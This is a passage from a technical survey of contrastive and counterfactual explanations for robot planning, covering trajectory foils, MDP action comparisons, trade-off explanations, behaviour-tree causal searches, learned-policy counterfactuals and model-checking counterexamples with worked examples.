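The first term is the planner's ordinary cost, which here penalises fast movement. The second is the sum of the squared distances between the new trajectory and the drawn one, and α sets how heavily these distances count. The planner prompts the user to confirm whether they meant the corrected trajectory, ξ_C, and reports that its original trajectory had a lower cost than ξ_C.

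The correction saves the user from drawing a perfect trajectory, but it changes the foil. The formula measures closeness over the robot's whole configuration, while the user cared only about whether the robot approached from the front. A trajectory could be close by this measure and still approach the handle from the side. If α is small, the cost term can also pull the replacement back towards the trajectory the user was questioning.

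If the cost of ξ_C is no higher than that of the original trajectory, cost can't explain the choice. The planner that Brandão and colleagues used improves an initial guess step by step, so it can settle on a trajectory that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The explanation given in this case is that the planner would have needed an initial guess closer to ξ_C.

Another of their planners samples possible paths and keeps improving its best one until time runs out. Given ten seconds, it found a path to a shelf, but the imaginary user had expected the robot to go round the left of a table. The researchers reran the search with a longer limit and stopped it when its path came close to the expected one, after about 30 seconds. The explanation was that the planner had too little time and would have found the user's route in 30 seconds. This explanation is about the search, not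 any drawback of the foil. An engineer could act on it by raising the time limit, but it doesn't explain why that route was harder to find.

The same group also explains failures in which the planner finds no trajectory. The software tries removing every combination of constraints and looks for a solution that relaxes the original requirements as little as possible. When the robot could not reach a water tap, the explanation was that it would succeed with no speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres from its actual position. The number of combinations doubles with each added constraint, so the search soon requires a lot of computation.

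### Comparing single actions in an MDP

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) compares actions in one state at a time. Its robot crosses a 5×5 grid and tries to keep the distance short. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A successful move therefore takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average.

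At cell 10 the robot can go east to cell 11 or south to cell 15. Let ρ(*s*) be the expected number of attempts needed to reach the destination from cell *s*. The values are 6.67 for cell 10, which is six moves away, 5.56 for cell 11, which is five moves away, and 10.00 for cell 15, which is nine. Chen and colleagues define the impact of an action as the average of these values over the cells where the robot might end up:

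ω(*s*, *a*) = Σ_*s′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ρ(*s′*)

For the two actions at cell 10, this gives:

- ω(10, east) = 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 5.67
- ω(10, south) = 0.9 × 10.00 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 9.67

The gap is 4.00. The attempt made at cell 10 would add one to both figures, and the chance of getting stuck adds 0.67 to both, so neither affects the gap. The gap is therefore 0.9 × (10.00 − 5.56), which is four extra moves at 1.11 attempts each, multiplied by the 0.9 probability that the robot reaches cell 15.

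A robot can't usefully explain every step of a long route, so Chen and colleagues use these gaps to pick out the critical states. A state is critical if the gap between its highest and lowest impact exceeds a threshold α:

max_*a* ω(*s*, *a*) − min_*a* ω(*s*, *a*) > α

With α = 0, five of the 25 cells are critical (5, 7, 10, 12 and 14), and the robot's route goes through the first four. The explanation covers those four and describes all other decisions as leading to equivalent routes. If the designer raised α to 4, cell 10 would no longer be critical, and the explanation would leave out the choice between east and south.

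Two further measures supply the reasons. Responsibility is an action's impact minus the lowest impact available in that state:

ζ(*s*, *a*) = ω(*s*, *a*) − min_*a′* ω(*s*, *a′*)

Constrictiveness describes how much an action limits later choices. The software follows the possible routes after the action and counts the actions available at the critical states along them. A higher count means the action is less constrictive.

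| At cell 10 | East (fact) | South (foil) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact (expected distance remaining) | 5.67 | 9.67 |
| Responsibility | 0 | 4 |
| Actions at critical states ahead | 4 | 2 |

The action the robot chose gets a responsibility of zero, which looks odd. The formula measures each value from the lowest one, and the values here are distances, so the best action has the lowest value. If the values were rewards, the best action would get the highest score. Here the 4 is how much longer the route would be with the foil, and it supports the sentence "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route."

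The software uses the counts of 4 and 2 to generate another reason, that east leaves the most flexible route. However, the robot's planner minimised distance without taking flexibility into account.

### Stating a trade-off between objectives

The distance calculation involves only one objective. Most robots have several, and a single total can hide a choice that people would want to know about. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that has to cross a building quickly, without bumping into things and without intruding on private areas. Its planner minimises a weighted sum:

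*C*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_*i* *k_i* *QA_i*(*s*, *a*)

Each *QA_i* measures one objective, called a quality attribute, and the weight *k_i* sets how much it counts. To explain a route, the software splits the sum back into its parts and describes each in suitable terms. It gives travel time in minutes and collisions as an expected number. A total score for intrusiveness would mean little, so the software counts the places where the robot is not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.

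The person doesn't need to supply a foil. For each objective in turn, the software looks for a policy that does better on that objective:

1. It takes the chosen policy's value for objective *i* and subtracts a minimum improvement, δ_*i*, to get a target, θ_*i*.
2. It solves the planning problem again under the constraint that the expected value of objective *i* is no higher than θ_*i*. The other objectives keep their weights, and objective *i* gets a small one.
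3. It compares the resulting policy with the chosen one, objective by objective.

Suppose the chosen route takes ten minutes and the designer wants an alternative that is at least four minutes faster. Among the routes that take six minutes or less, the solver finds the one that does best on collisions and intrusiveness. This route is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other route could improve on it in one respect without being worse in another. If no route improves on the chosen one for a given objective, the robot can report that the chosen route already has the best possible value for that objective.

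Sukkerd and colleagues then fill in a fixed sentence pattern. In one of their examples, the robot would explain that it could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, that this would mean 0.4 more collisions on average, and that it decided the time saved wasn't worth the collisions. If the two routes are otherwise alike, the robot must weight one collision at least as heavily as 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes of delay. A user who disagrees can object to that specific trade-off.

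*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* points out that a very small δ_*i* can produce an alternative so close to the chosen policy that the comparison teaches the user little. If δ_*i* is large, there may be no policy that meets the target. The paper therefore suggests treating the target as a soft constraint, which an alternative can miss at a penalty as long as it still improves on the chosen policy. It leaves open how to set δ_*i* and the penalty, but suggests that δ_*i* could come from the user's question.

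Because the software picks its own foils, it may leave out the one the person had in mind. A bystander might ask about a route that is slower, more intrusive and more likely to cause a collision than the chosen one. Such a route is not Pareto-optimal, so the software would never present it as an alternative, even though "that one is worse in every way" would be a good answer.

### Foils for learned policies

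A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) has no planning model to restrict, but many such networks estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turn a foil into a policy by changing these values.

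Their example is an agent that has to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. Someone asks why it goes up and then right, rather than going right until it meets a wall and then up. The software adds a bonus, *Q_I*, to the agent's learned values, *Q_t*:

*Q_f*(*s*, *a*) = *Q_t*(*s*, *a*) + *Q_I*(*s*, *a*)

The bonus is large enough to make "right" more attractive than the learned action and, once there is a wall, to make "up" more attractive instead. The agent then chooses actions from *Q_f* in its usual way. Since the foil is only a preference, the agent can still depart from it if another action leads to more long-term reward, including more chances to follow the foil later. A setting controls how far into the future the agent counts rewards. At zero, the agent follows the foil rigidly as long as the bonus is strong.

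The bonus fades as the agent gets further from the state in which the person asked the question. Its weight is exp(−(*d*/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from that state and σ is a constant the designer chooses. The weight falls to 37% of its original value at a distance of σ, 2% at 2σ, and about 0.01% at 3σ, where the agent is following its learned policy again.

To compare the two policies, the software simulates both from the same state. This requires the transition probabilities, which a second machine-learning model can learn if nobody has supplied them. Other programs translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms a person can understand, such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal". The software then removes the consequences that both policies share and reports the rest.

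*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets people describe the foil in ordinary language. A language model works out what kind of comparison a question needs and passes the question to the right program. Given a few examples, the best of four models chose correctly for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The learned controller runs two pumps that keep the water in a set of tanks at target levels. The researchers tested the system only in a simulation of these tanks, but a similar method could apply to a robot with a learned policy and a simulator.

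The system accepts three kinds of foil:

- **A different action:** for example, setting the first pump to 2.5 volts for a while.
- **A different manner:** for example, controlling the pumps more conservatively.
- **A different policy:** for example, a simple controller that switches each pump between two settings. A language model writes the code for this, another checks that it does what the person asked, and a third helps to correct mistakes.

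The second kind depends on turning a word like "conservative" into a number. The system uses the formula

*a*_*t*^new = *a*_*t*−1^new + α(*a*_*t*^prev − *a*_*t*−1^new)

where *a*^prev is the action in the original run and *a*^new is the action in the foil. A conservative controller has an α between 0 and 1, and an aggressive one has an α above 1. Suppose a pump is at 2 volts and the original controller raises it to 4 and holds it there. With α = 0.3, the foil goes to 2.6 volts and then to 3.02. With α = 1.5, it jumps to 5. This is a reasonable reading of "conservative", but a cautious engineer might have meant keeping the tanks well below the brim. The formula also smooths the actions from the original run, so the foil does not react to the different water levels it causes, as a real conservative controller would.

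In one of the system's comparisons, the water level in one tank had briefly moved away from its target, and the person asked about doing the opposite. The simulation showed that this would have helped that tank but made the same problem worse in another, worsening control overall. Kim and colleagues could explain this by the way the pumps share water between tanks. Looking only at the first tank would have made the foil seem like an improvement.

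### What the robot does after the foil

A foil usually specifies only a small part of what the robot would have done, and methods differ in how they fill in the rest.

| Method | How long the foil lasts | What the robot does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues, adding an action | One action, at any time | The planner chooses everything else afresh |
| Krarup and colleagues, replacing an action | One action, at a fixed moment | Everything earlier stays, and the planner chooses the rest afresh |
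| Chen and colleagues | One attempt | It takes the best remaining route |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | The whole journey | Nothing is left over, because the foil is a complete policy |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Until the bonus fades | It drifts back to the learned policy |
| Kim and colleagues | A set period, 200 seconds in their examples | The learned policy takes over again |

At cell 10, the gap of 4 assumes that the robot tries to go south only once and, if it gets stuck, goes east instead. A robot that kept trying to go south until it reached cell 15 would need 1.11 attempts on average to get there and 10.00 more to reach the destination. That total of 11.11, compared with 6.67 for going east, would make the gap 4.44.

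The figure for cell 15 depends on a larger assumption, evidently that the robot can't turn round. That cell is next to cell 10, which is only six moves from the destination, yet its value corresponds to nine moves. If the robot could turn round, it could go back to cell 10 and finish in seven moves, or 7.78 attempts. The impact of going south would then be 0.9 × 7.78 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 7.67, and the gap would halve from 4 to 2.

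With a learned policy, the continuation can also make the foil look worse than it is. Suppose the delivery robot used corridor A throughout its training and rarely reached the far end of C. If the simulation sends it down C and then returns control to its network, it may get lost there. The person would hear that C leads to a long delay, although a robot with some practice there would have had no trouble. A planner that chooses the best continuation shows whether C was a bad choice, while returning control to the network shows how this particular robot would have performed after taking C. An operator deciding whether to overrule the robot may need the second result, and an engineer deciding whether to retrain it may need both.

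### Errors in the predictions

All these comparisons depend on a model of what the robot's actions lead to, and such models are never exact. Some errors don't distort the comparison because they affect both sides equally. Suppose moves on the 25-cell map actually succeed only 80% of the time. Each move then takes 1.25 attempts on average, so both routes take longer than the robot says, but the gap is still 0.8 × (9 × 1.25 − 5 × 1.25) = 4.

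An error that affects only one route changes the reported gap by the full size of the error. Suppose instead that the five moves from cell 11 to the destination succeed only half the time, perhaps because the floor is slippery, and that the rest of the model is correct. Cell 11 would actually be 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 attempts from the destination, the same as cell 15, so neither action would be better. The robot would still report a gap of 4 in favour of going east.

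A model learned from the robot's own experience is likely to predict the consequences of the chosen action more accurately than those of the foil, because its training data contains far more examples of the actions the robot usually takes. Errors also build up over a long simulation, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction.

A simulation can mislead even when every probability in it is right. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating a single path by following the most likely outcome at each step. Suppose the monster has a 10% chance of catching the agent at each step of the foil. The most likely outcome is always that the agent escapes, so the simulated path shows the agent reaching the goal safely. Over ten steps, though, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The researchers also mention keeping the full range of outcomes,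 which would avoid this problem but give the person more to take in. The programs that turn states into words can also make mistakes. If one fails to recognise a trap, the explanation will omit it.

The effect of a wrong prediction on an explanation depends on how the robot made its choice. A planner uses the same map to choose corridor A and to explain that choice. If the map shows corridor C as longer than it is, the explanation that C would have taken longer is false about the building, but it is faithful because that comparison produced the decision. A learned network may have made its choice without using the simulator that supplies its explanation. In that case, even a perfect simulation could show only that the foil would have turned out badly, not that the network avoided it for that reason.

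## Finding the change in the situation that would have changed the action

To answer a counterfactual question, the delivery robot keeps its policy the same and looks for a change in the situation that would have sent it down corridor C.

With the earlier penalties of one point per metre and five per person, corridors A and C tie at 25 points. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing A, either a second person in A or an extra metre of length would have made the robot take C. Both explanations are correct, and the planner's calculation doesn't favour either. Most bystanders would rather hear about the person, because a corridor's length doesn't change.

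In mathematical terms, the software has to

minimise *d*(*s*, *s′*) subject to π(*s′*) = *a′*

where *s* is the real situation, *s′* is an imagined one, *a′* is the foil and *d* measures how far apart the two situations are. Checking the condition is easy if the software can run the policy on *s′*. It is harder to decide what *d* should measure and which imagined situations to allow.

### What counts as the smallest change

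The simplest measure is sparsity, the number of variables that change, but it can favour unrealistic changes. Corridor B is 30 metres long and has four people in it, which comes to 50 points. The robot would have taken B if it had been only 4 metres long, because its total would then have been 24. That changes only one variable, but the corridor's length is fixed. The robot would also have taken B if two of the four people there had moved to A and the other two to C, because B would then have come to 30 points, and A and C to 35 each. This changes three variables, but it could easily happen.

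Another measure, proximity, adds up the sizes of the changes. If a metre counts as much as a person, shortening B is a change of 26, while moving the people is a change of 8 (four fewer in B and two more in each of the others). But if a designer gives a metre a tenth of the weight of a person, shortening B is a change of 2.6 and is again the smaller change.

Designers can also restrict which situations the search may use. For example, a plausibility rule could exclude situations in which a corridor shrinks. Without such rules, the software can check how close an imagined situation is to the ones in its data. A designer might also require actionable changes, meaning ones the listener could make, but sometimes there are none. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compares explanations for smart environments, includes a scene in which nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, so the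 counterfactual explanation amounted to the ordinary causal one in different words.

Finally, the software can report one change or several different ones. A varied set is more likely to include something the listener finds useful, but it takes longer to read.

These measures are poor predictors of which explanations people like. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations of software that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Across the three tasks, sparsity, proximity and closeness to the data each correlated at less than 0.1 with the combined ratings. People seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The study was too small to detect modest effects within a task, and none of the tasks involved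 a robot. Still, the results give designers little reason to assume that listeners would choose the change that is smallest by some formula.

### Turning a behaviour tree into a causal model

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, automate the search for robots that run on behaviour trees. At regular intervals, the robot's software sends a signal called a tick to the top of the tree, and the signal passes down through the branches from left to right. At the ends of the branches are condition nodes, which check something, and action nodes, which do something. Each node reports success or failure, and an action node can also report that it is still running. Two kinds of node control the order:

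- **Sequence:** runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed.
- **Fallback:** runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not fail.

A simple tree for the delivery robot might have a fallback at the top with two branches. One is a sequence that checks whether corridor A is clear and then enters it. The other enters corridor C. If somebody is blocking A, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to C.

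The method turns the tree into a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a function that calculates each variable from its causes. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it reported, and action nodes get a third for the action they chose. Many of the arrows come from the tree's structure. In the delivery robot's tree, for example, whether "enter A" runs depends on what the check reported.

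The tree does not show how the outside world works, so an engineer has to list which variables each condition or action node reads and which it can alter, and describe how those variables affect one another. An action may alter a variable that a later node reads, so the model keeps separate copies of a variable for different stages of the tick to stop an effect from becoming its own cause.

When somebody asks a question, the search works as follows:

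1. It uses the robot's log to restore every variable to its value at the moment in question.
2. It discards the variables that cannot affect the decision.
3. It forces one of the remaining variables to take a different value and recalculates everything that depends on it. This is called an intervention, written Do(*X* = *x′*).
4. If the result is the foil, it saves that change as an explanation.
5. After trying every other value of every variable, it returns all the explanations it has saved. If there are none, it tries changing two variables at once, then three, up to a set limit.

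Suppose the delivery robot found corridor A blocked and took C, and somebody asks why it didn't enter A. The search finds two single changes that would have made it enter A: the check could have succeeded, or A could have been clear. Skipping the check would not have worked, because "enter A" runs only after the check succeeds. Both explanations are correct, but "because the check failed" is little use to anyone but an engineer.

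Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs a memory exercise, in which it shows the user a sequence of symbols to repeat back. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

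That answer looks more exact than it is, because frustration is a continuous variable and the search can try only a limited number of values. If the search used steps of 0.1, a robot whose real cut-off was 0.75 would give the same explanation. The caregiver may also want to know why frustration was 0.8. The method allows this follow-up question and can trace causes back through earlier ticks, provided the engineer's model includes them.

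The causal model makes some explanations more realistic. In the exercise, longer sequences slow the user's responses, so when the search tries a shorter sequence, the model also shortens the response time. A method that treated the two as unrelated could combine a short sequence with a slow response that the user would never have given. But the causal method does not check whether the first change is plausible. It also ranks any change to one variable above any change to two, so it would choose the 4-metre corridor rather than the people moving.

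The number of combinations to try grows quickly. The exercise robot's causal model has 177 variables. If each had ten other possible values, there would be 1,770 single changes to try but more than 1.5 million pairs of changes.

### Can the search recover a known cause?

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a robot's behaviour tree from one starting situation, altered a single variable and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, they asked the software to explain the first difference. The software passed if its explanations included the altered variable, a result the researchers call target recovery.

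They first tried 1,800 alterations on randomly generated trees with up to eight condition or action nodes. The robot's behaviour changed in 687 cases, and the search recovered the altered variable in all of them. They then tested the memory exercise, which has a 33-node tree and 26 variables describing the situation. They altered a simulated user's frustration, attention, reactivity or memory, with 50 runs for each. Behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 runs, and the search recovered the altered variable in all 196. The search took 0.5 seconds on average and at most 1.3.

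This perfect score shows mainly that the software works as designed. Changing the altered variable back should restore the original behaviour, so a search that tries every single change in an accurate model could hardly miss it. The model was accurate because the researchers wrote both it and the simulation it describes.

The exercise also required only that the altered variable appear somewhere in the answer. The search returned up to 37 explanations for one question, and almost 19 on average when the researchers had altered the user's memory. A caregiver who received them all would still have to work out which one mattered. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations for relevance but have not tested any of them on people.

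For comparison, the researchers gave two language models the same descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal model, along with the robot's log. They asked each model for a single reason in one version of the test and for several in another.

| Method | Altered variable recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 100% | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 4.3 s |
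| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 53% | 23.8 s |

When asked for one reason, phi4 cited nonexistent variables in 188 of its 190 usable answers. But the one-reason test was rather unfair, since the search could list dozens of explanations and needed only one to match. Both models are small enough to run on a single desktop computer. Love and colleagues expect invented reasons to remain a problem even in more elaborate systems. However, the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

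One reason the search would be harder to use on a real robot is that the engineer's model has to be complete. If the engineer forgets that an action can change a variable, the search will miss every explanation that depends on this effect, and the answer will not show that any are missing.

The method also assumes determinism, meaning that the same situation must always lead to the same result. The simulated users varied a little, but the researchers fixed the random numbers in advance so that each run was repeatable. A real robot's estimate of frustration might fluctuate by 0.1 from one moment to the next, and then a level of 0.7 would not guarantee that the robot repeated the sequence.

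*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) shows one way to define a smallest change when outcomes are uncertain, although it changes the actions in a recorded run rather than the situation. The method looks for the policy that changes the fewest actions while keeping the expected reward above a set threshold, even under the least favourable possible model. A search over situations could likewise accept a change only if it leads to the foil under every possible model.

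### Searching around a learned policy

A neural network has no tree to convert into a causal model, but software can still test how it responds to imagined situations. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that choose among a fixed set of actions. The method needs no access to the network's internals. It queries the policy itself instead of a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the policy), so a surrogate's errors can't affect the results.

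The user first describes the situation as a list of variables, some numerical and some categorical. The distance between two situations is

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = Σ |*x_j* − *x′_j*| + Σ 𝟙(*x_j* ≠ *x′_j*)

The first sum covers the numerical variables, such as a position on a grid. The second covers the categorical variables, such as colour, and adds 1 for each that differs.

The search starts from the real situation and tries every situation one unit away, then two units away, and so on. If the policy still chooses the same action, the search adds the new situation to the robustness region and tries its neighbours. If the action changes, the search records a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. The minimal counterfactuals are those closest to the real situation. Unlike a single counterfactual, the robustness region shows how much could change without affecting the decision.

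Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive them to another. They compared a network at different stages of its training.

| Situation | Training | Action | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is where the passenger is | None | North, into a wall | 9 |
| Taxi is where the passenger is | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi is where the passenger is | Full | Pick up | 3 |
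| Taxi is away from the passenger | Half | North, the wrong way | 1 |
| Taxi is away from the passenger | Full | South | 125 |

The three situations in which the trained taxi picks up the passenger differ only in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pick-up. If the taxi is moved one cell away or the passenger is at another landmark, the taxi drives instead, as it should under a sensible policy. The region of 125 situations for driving south is also a good sign, since the taxi should drive south from many positions and for many destinations.

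A small region can reflect precision, as with the pick-up, or confusion, as with the half-trained taxi that went north. To judge the decision, an engineer has to look at which changes alter the action. In another test, an agent was moving forward through an empty room towards a goal, and the region contained only two situations. Starting one cell further up would have made the agent turn right, which Elashkin and Grumberg interpret as a sign of a brittle policy.

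The results also depend on how the user describes the situation. The passenger's landmark is a category, so moving the passenger across the whole map counts as one unit, while moving the taxi two cells counts as two. Entering the passenger's position as coordinates instead would change the distances and perhaps the counterfactuals.

STACHE's minimal counterfactuals show what would have led to any different action, rather than to the particular one a person asks about (the foil). If someone asks why the taxi picked up the passenger instead of dropping one off, the nearest situation that leads to a drop-off may lie beyond situations in which the taxi drives, where the search stops. STACHE also does not check whether the taxi could ever reach the situations it reports, which can give people false beliefs about the policy.

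### Generating images

Many robots work from camera images made up of thousands of pixels. Searching these pixel by pixel would be impractical, and the smallest change that altered the action might be invisible to a person. Researchers therefore turned to neural networks that generate images. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and identifies only five methods that explain an action by showing a counterfactual situation. Three of them use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates data and another tries to distinguish it from real data.

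Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, worked with Atari video games. One of their networks compresses a game image into a short code that leaves out whatever would reveal the agent's action. Another, the generator, rebuilds the image from that code and a list of the agent's action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the software looks for an internal representation *z* that minimises

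‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − π(*z*, *a′*))

Here *z*₀ represents the original image, and π(*z*, *a′*) is the probability that the agent would choose the foil. The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the foil more likely. The generator then combines the original code with the new action probabilities to draw an image. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, and the new image shows that it would have moved right if one enemy had been missing.

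The method finds the smallest change in the agent's internal numbers, which may not look like the smallest change to a person watching the screen. It can also generate impossible images. In a submarine game, it once drew two submarines, although its training images never showed more than one. When 30 people rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6, generated images averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97.

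Olson and colleagues then tested whether the images could help people spot a faulty agent. They trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal one. After watching videos of both, 57% of 30 participants picked out the faulty agent. After seeing the counterfactual images, 90% did, and 60% could also identify the fault.

Another 30 people saw real game images instead. For each decision, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The share who identified the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Even with so many frames, the closest match often differed in many irrelevant ways, such as extra enemies. So a realistic image can be a worse explanation than a slightly unrealistic one that changes less.

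The faulty agent was fairly easy to detect from the generated images because its ship never moved in them. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, point out that participants only had to notice an object that stayed the same, which is much easier than understanding an agent's strategy. Olson and colleagues had also chosen a setting for the faulty agent that made the changes in its images easier to see, so the two sets of images differed in more than the agent.

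Huber and colleagues also criticise the method itself, because its training does not directly require the agent to choose the foil when it sees the new image. Saulières describes a counterfactual image for the game Ms. Pac-Man that was supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the image.

Huber and colleagues treat the problem as image translation. They sort game images by the action the agent chooses and train a GAN to turn an image from one group into one from another, much as other software turns horses into zebras without altering the background. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost or may not have recognised the path. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

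### Situations the robot could have reached

The delivery robot could instead limit its search to situations that its own actions might lead to. It might say that if it waited and a second person entered corridor A, it would take C. It could also say that if it had stopped on the way to let someone pass, it would have found two people in A. Distance is then the number of actions between the real situation and the imagined one, regardless of how much else changes.

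*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares three versions of this approach, called RACCER, with Huber and colleagues' generator, adapted to work with numbers instead of images. RACCER favors situations that are few actions away, that the policy would probably reach, and that the actions reliably lead to. The original version searches a tree of possible actions. The other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies action sequences and selects promising ones. RACCER-Advance looks for sequences that start from the present, while RACCER-Rewind looks for different sequences that could have come before it.

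The researchers tested the methods on a policy that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated hire scheme, using 38 variables such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They chose 100 decisions in which the best action was much better than the worst. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Variables changed | Plausible situations |
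|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A situation counted as plausible if it obeyed three rules about capacity, such as no station holding more bikes than it had room for. RACCER's situations always obeyed the rules because it found them by running the simulation. The generator, which produces all the variables at once without modelling how they depend on each other, broke a rule in 18% of cases. It produced situations almost instantly, but needed about 16 hours of training first. RACCER took three minutes, which an engineer investigating a fault might accept but a bystander would not.

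None of the four produced a simple explanation. Even RACCER changed 31% of the variables, or about 12 of the 38, and the generator changed about 26. Miller found that people want one or two causes, so something would still have to pick out the changes that mattered. The counterfactuals may not have been very interesting either, because the researchers accepted any change of action, even moving four bikes instead of five.

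## Counterexamples that show a robot breaking a requirement

Unlike the counterfactuals in the bicycle study, a counterexample has to break a requirement that somebody has set, so it is more likely to matter. A single case can also refute a bystander's guess about how the delivery robot decides, but researchers have built most counterexample-finding tools for engineers and safety certifiers.

### What a model checker does

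A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a precise requirement, and checks whether every run the model allows meets the requirement. The result is either a guarantee that they all do or a counterexample trace, which is a run that breaks the requirement (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*).

One example is a self-driving car with a fault that ordinary testing could easily miss. One component plans the car's path, another limits how fast the car can steer at low speed, and a third brakes hard if the car strays from its path near an obstacle. Each component is simple to build on its own. But when the car makes a tight turn into traffic opposite a concrete barrier, it can't steer sharply enough to follow the path, so it drifts towards the barrier and brakes. Braking tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end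 up stuttering in the middle of the junction. A tester would find the fault only by trying that combination of turn, speed and barrier, whereas a model checker covers every combination in the model.

The guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual vehicle, and the same is true of a counterexample. If the slip rate in the model is too high, for instance, the real robot may meet a requirement that the model breaks.

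### When one bad path is not enough

Because sensors and motors sometimes fail, many requirements limit how likely something is instead of ruling it out, and a single path may not refute them. Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, use the example of a robot in a warehouse with nine cells:

| 1: charging station | 2 | 3: delivery area |
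|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8: pick-up area | 9: human zone |

The robot starts at the charging station and has to collect parts from the pick-up area and take them to the delivery area. If it enters the human zone, it stops. The requirement is that it enters the human zone with probability at most 0.3.

The model is a Markov decision process. At the charging station, the robot can choose to go east or south. If it tries to go south, it reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 and cell 2 with probability 0.1.

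In Feng and colleagues' counterexample, the robot goes south from cells 1, 4 and 5, east from cell 7 and north from cell 8. The human zone borders only cells 6 and 8, and cell 6 is not part of the counterexample. The robot must therefore enter the human zone from cell 8, the pick-up area, when it tries to go north and slips east.

Suppose every attempt to go north or south has a 10% chance of taking the robot east instead, and moves east always succeed. The most likely path into the human zone is 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.081. This is below 0.3, so the path doesn't show that the robot breaks the requirement.

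If the robot gets from cell 8 to cell 5, it turns south again and goes back to cell 8, where it can slip again. Each detour has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The path with one detour therefore has a probability of 0.066, the path with two has 0.053, and so on. Six paths, the last with five detours, are needed to reach a total of 0.306 and refute the requirement.

Six paths are manageable, but Feng and colleagues note that the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. A more compact counterexample is a critical subsystem, a part of the model in which the probability of reaching the bad state already exceeds the limit. Here it is cells 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, with one action for each. With the assumed odds, the robot enters the human zone with probability 0.47 without leaving these six cells.

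This calculation treats any path that leaves the six cells as safe. Some of those paths might also end in the human zone, so the true probability for the whole warehouse is at least 0.47. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses, in a proof, the fact that cutting a model down to a subsystem cannot raise the probability. So if the probability in a subsystem exceeds the limit, the whole model breaks the requirement.

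Small subsystems are easier to inspect but can be hard to find. According to *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019), deciding whether there is a subsystem with at most a given number of states is NP-complete even if the model leaves the robot no choices, so no known method is fast on every large model. Tools such as *SWITSS* (2020) therefore also look for subsystems that are small but not necessarily the smallest.

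*High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) finds the smallest set of commands in the model's source code that are enough to break the requirement, which suits an engineer who wrote the code. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses small decision trees to show the decisions that lead to the error.

### Finding the counterexample and its explanation together

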